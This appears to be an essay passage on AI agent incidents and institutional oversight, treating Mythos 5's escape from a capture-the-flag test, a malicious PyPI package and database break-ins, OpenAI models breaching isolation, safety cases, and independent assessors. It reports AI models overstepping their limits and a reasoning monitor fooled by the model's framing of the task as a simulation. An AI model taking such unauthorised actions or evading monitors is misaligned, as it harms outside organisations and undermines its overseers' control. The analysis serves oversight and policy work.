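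A failure that is rare in one setting can be common in another. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The true rate in that setting was probably between about 11% and 35%.

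Testers can study a rare failure with little effort if they know which conditions cause it. Anthropic did not know them in advance. Its checks before release did not reveal the problem, and it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and could not be solved within the rules. It has since added one, and has built tests that recreate parts of incidents at other companies. Gatekeepers could require every developer to build such tests from other companies' public errors. But a new kind of failure would probably still first occur outside a test.

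### Reviewers fall behind

By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments, the tasks its models practise on, faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged the faulty ones, and people reviewed each flag. Some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. During a freeze that began in April and lasted about a month, the company flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems and put them back only after fixing them.

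These reviewers worked for the company that made the material, and software pointed them to the problems. A clinic or court should not assume that its own staff would do better.

There is also too much material for people to read. After the break-ins, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 working years to read them.

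Claude's review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. To measure how well the search works, testers would have to hide a few hundred invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many it finds.

AI reviewers also make mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, one type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning kept describing the environment as a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic made a similar mistake in July, when it said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September the company said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude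 had written, and concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task.

A signed verification statement still identifies who is responsible, and a court can still penalise the signer. But the statement is good evidence that the work is right only if the signer can find the errors. An institution could test this by planting errors and reject signatures from people who miss most of them.

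### Actions that nobody can withdraw

A lawyer can withdraw a brief, and a judge can take an order off the docket, but removing the malicious software package that Mythos 5 published did not undo its effects. The model had put the package on PyPI, the public library from which most users of the programming language Python install software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

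People can limit the damage from an action only after someone notices it. According to Fortune (2026), none of the affected organisations had detected the break-ins before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach one. Another break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026 and came to light only in August.

Institutions therefore need to do more of their checking before an agent acts. They could sort its possible actions by how hard they are to reverse. An agent that drafts a refill request could work alone, while one that sends it to the pharmacy would need approval until it qualified for the kind of staged permission Utah is testing. Submitting a form to a police department, paying money and deleting records would also need approval. The rule is easiest to enforce if the software blocks those steps until a person approves them, because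 a written list can easily leave something out, as the Philadelphia instructions did.

Automatic blocking can cover actions too numerous for people to approve. Anthropic has built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden. When it detects an attempt to escape a test, it blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. The company says its new blocking monitors reliably catch behaviour like that in the break-ins, but, as with other tests, it checked them against failures it already knew about.

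### OpenAI's pause and safety cases

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity evaluations, the company's models also got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that incident as a sign of growing risk, along with early evidence that a coming model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards the company has adopted since.

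OpenAI's suspension covered more activity than Anthropic's October suspension but lasted 11 days. Anthropic's covers only live internet access in internal evaluations and has no end date. Anthropic had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing some work but "neither is stopping". Each company decided for itself when to resume, while Cruise had to satisfy the DMV.

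During its pause, on September 28, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Safety cases are the written, evidence-based arguments that California's DMV requires for driverless cars. They come from older safety-critical industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses how to apply them to advanced AI. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

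A safety case makes a company's reasoning easier to challenge. For a test like the one in Philadelphia, the main claim might be that the model cannot change anything outside the company. The supporting claims would be that the test has no live internet connection, that someone has tried to break the isolation and failed, and that monitors catch most attempts. A reviewer could ask for the evidence behind each claim. If Anthropic had written down that its instructions prevented harmful submissions, a reviewer might have noticed that the instructions did not mention forms.

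OpenAI's promises have become more specific since September. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated October 23, describes moving training and evaluation offline and having the company's strongest models attack the barriers. Those models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. It is better for the company to find such flaws itself, but they show that the isolation was still incomplete when the models tested it.

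By November 18 OpenAI had a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and it automatically halts a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. The 35 seconds are counted from the order, so a fast shutdown could be irrelevant if the problem is discovered late. Anthropic, for example, took 72 days to find the Philadelphia tip.

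OpenAI has since proposed that all developers prove their safeguards work before exceeding each of a series of capability limits, starting with how well people can monitor a model. The proposal leaves open where the first limit would be and how a developer would pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). If no outside body can reject a developer's safety case, the developer both writes the case and decides whether it is good enough.

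### What outside assessors can see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the break-ins. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. Quinn Emanuel also interviewed many employees for its review of Cruise, but METR is studying the models' behaviour as well as the company's conduct.

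Preparing for outside review produced a result before METR's investigation began. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts with internet access that its first search had missed, which led it to the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic has also published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 attack so other researchers can check its interpretation.

The UK AI Security Institute gathers independent evidence by running its own tests. It published its account of Mythos 5's behaviour on August 4 and issued a further report in October alongside Anthropic's. But it depends on companies for access. In September the *Financial Times* revealed that Anthropic had not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Liam Byrne, a British MP, responded that Britain could not lead on AI security if its institute could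 not test the most advanced models before release. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 in its simulation, but the institute had no chance to check this before the model's release.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors invited into the company. The protocols cover a secure workplace on site, discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and how long assessors must wait before publishing. A waiting period makes sense when a report describes a security hole that criminals could use. If an incident has already affected someone outside the company, the assessors should be free to warn that person at once.

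These arrangements are more open than a private review, but they exist because the companies agreed to them. A hospital accreditor can refuse to certify a hospital that hides its records, but an AI assessor can only complain if a developer turns it away. OpenAI's own policy paper calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. A government could go further by making access for independent assessors a condition of selling a model and requiring the developer to publish a list of what it withheld and why. Courts and other gatekeepers could then at least tell whether anyone independent had tested the version in front of them.

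### The case for lighter rules

Strict rules also harm people. Those without a regular doctor may have no easy way to renew a prescription, and those without a lawyer may have to choose between an AI draft and no help. If newer systems make fewer errors than the people they replace, every month of extra checking leaves patients and litigants with the worse option. An expiry rule could make the extra checking permanent. Doctronic spent seven months in the first phase of Utah's pilot, so if every model update restarted that phase, a company that updated monthly would never leave it.

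Some evidence supports this view. Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with AI, and Charlotin credits better tools for the recent fall in false citations. Biased reasoning has generally become less common across Anthropic's released models, and the 30% rate in the newer ones is well below Mythos 5's 80%. But that last comparison is seriously limited, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The rates may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

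The strongest support would come from directly comparing AI with existing practice on an institution's own work. For prescription renewals, doctors would run the record check proposed for Utah on decisions from both the AI and ordinary clinics, without knowing which made each decision. They should count severe errors separately, because a system can make fewer mistakes overall but more of the dangerous ones.

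A court could randomly offer a tested AI drafting tool to half of the people who file without lawyers and give the rest the usual help. Suppose judges reject 10% of filings from the usual-help group for procedural faults. With about 1,350 people in each group, the court would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 7% among those offered the tool. The court should also count invented citations and lost cases, since a well-formatted filing can still harm the person who signs it.

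Institutions would also need to compare AI agents with human assistants who have the same permissions, measuring how many harmful or unauthorised actions each takes per 1,000 tasks and how long it takes someone to notice them. If agents did better on both measures across several versions, institutions would have good reason to replace approval of each action with spot checks. For actions such as deleting records or sending money, they would need evidence about the worst cases as well, because an agent with a low average rate of harmful actions could still do serious harm to individuals.
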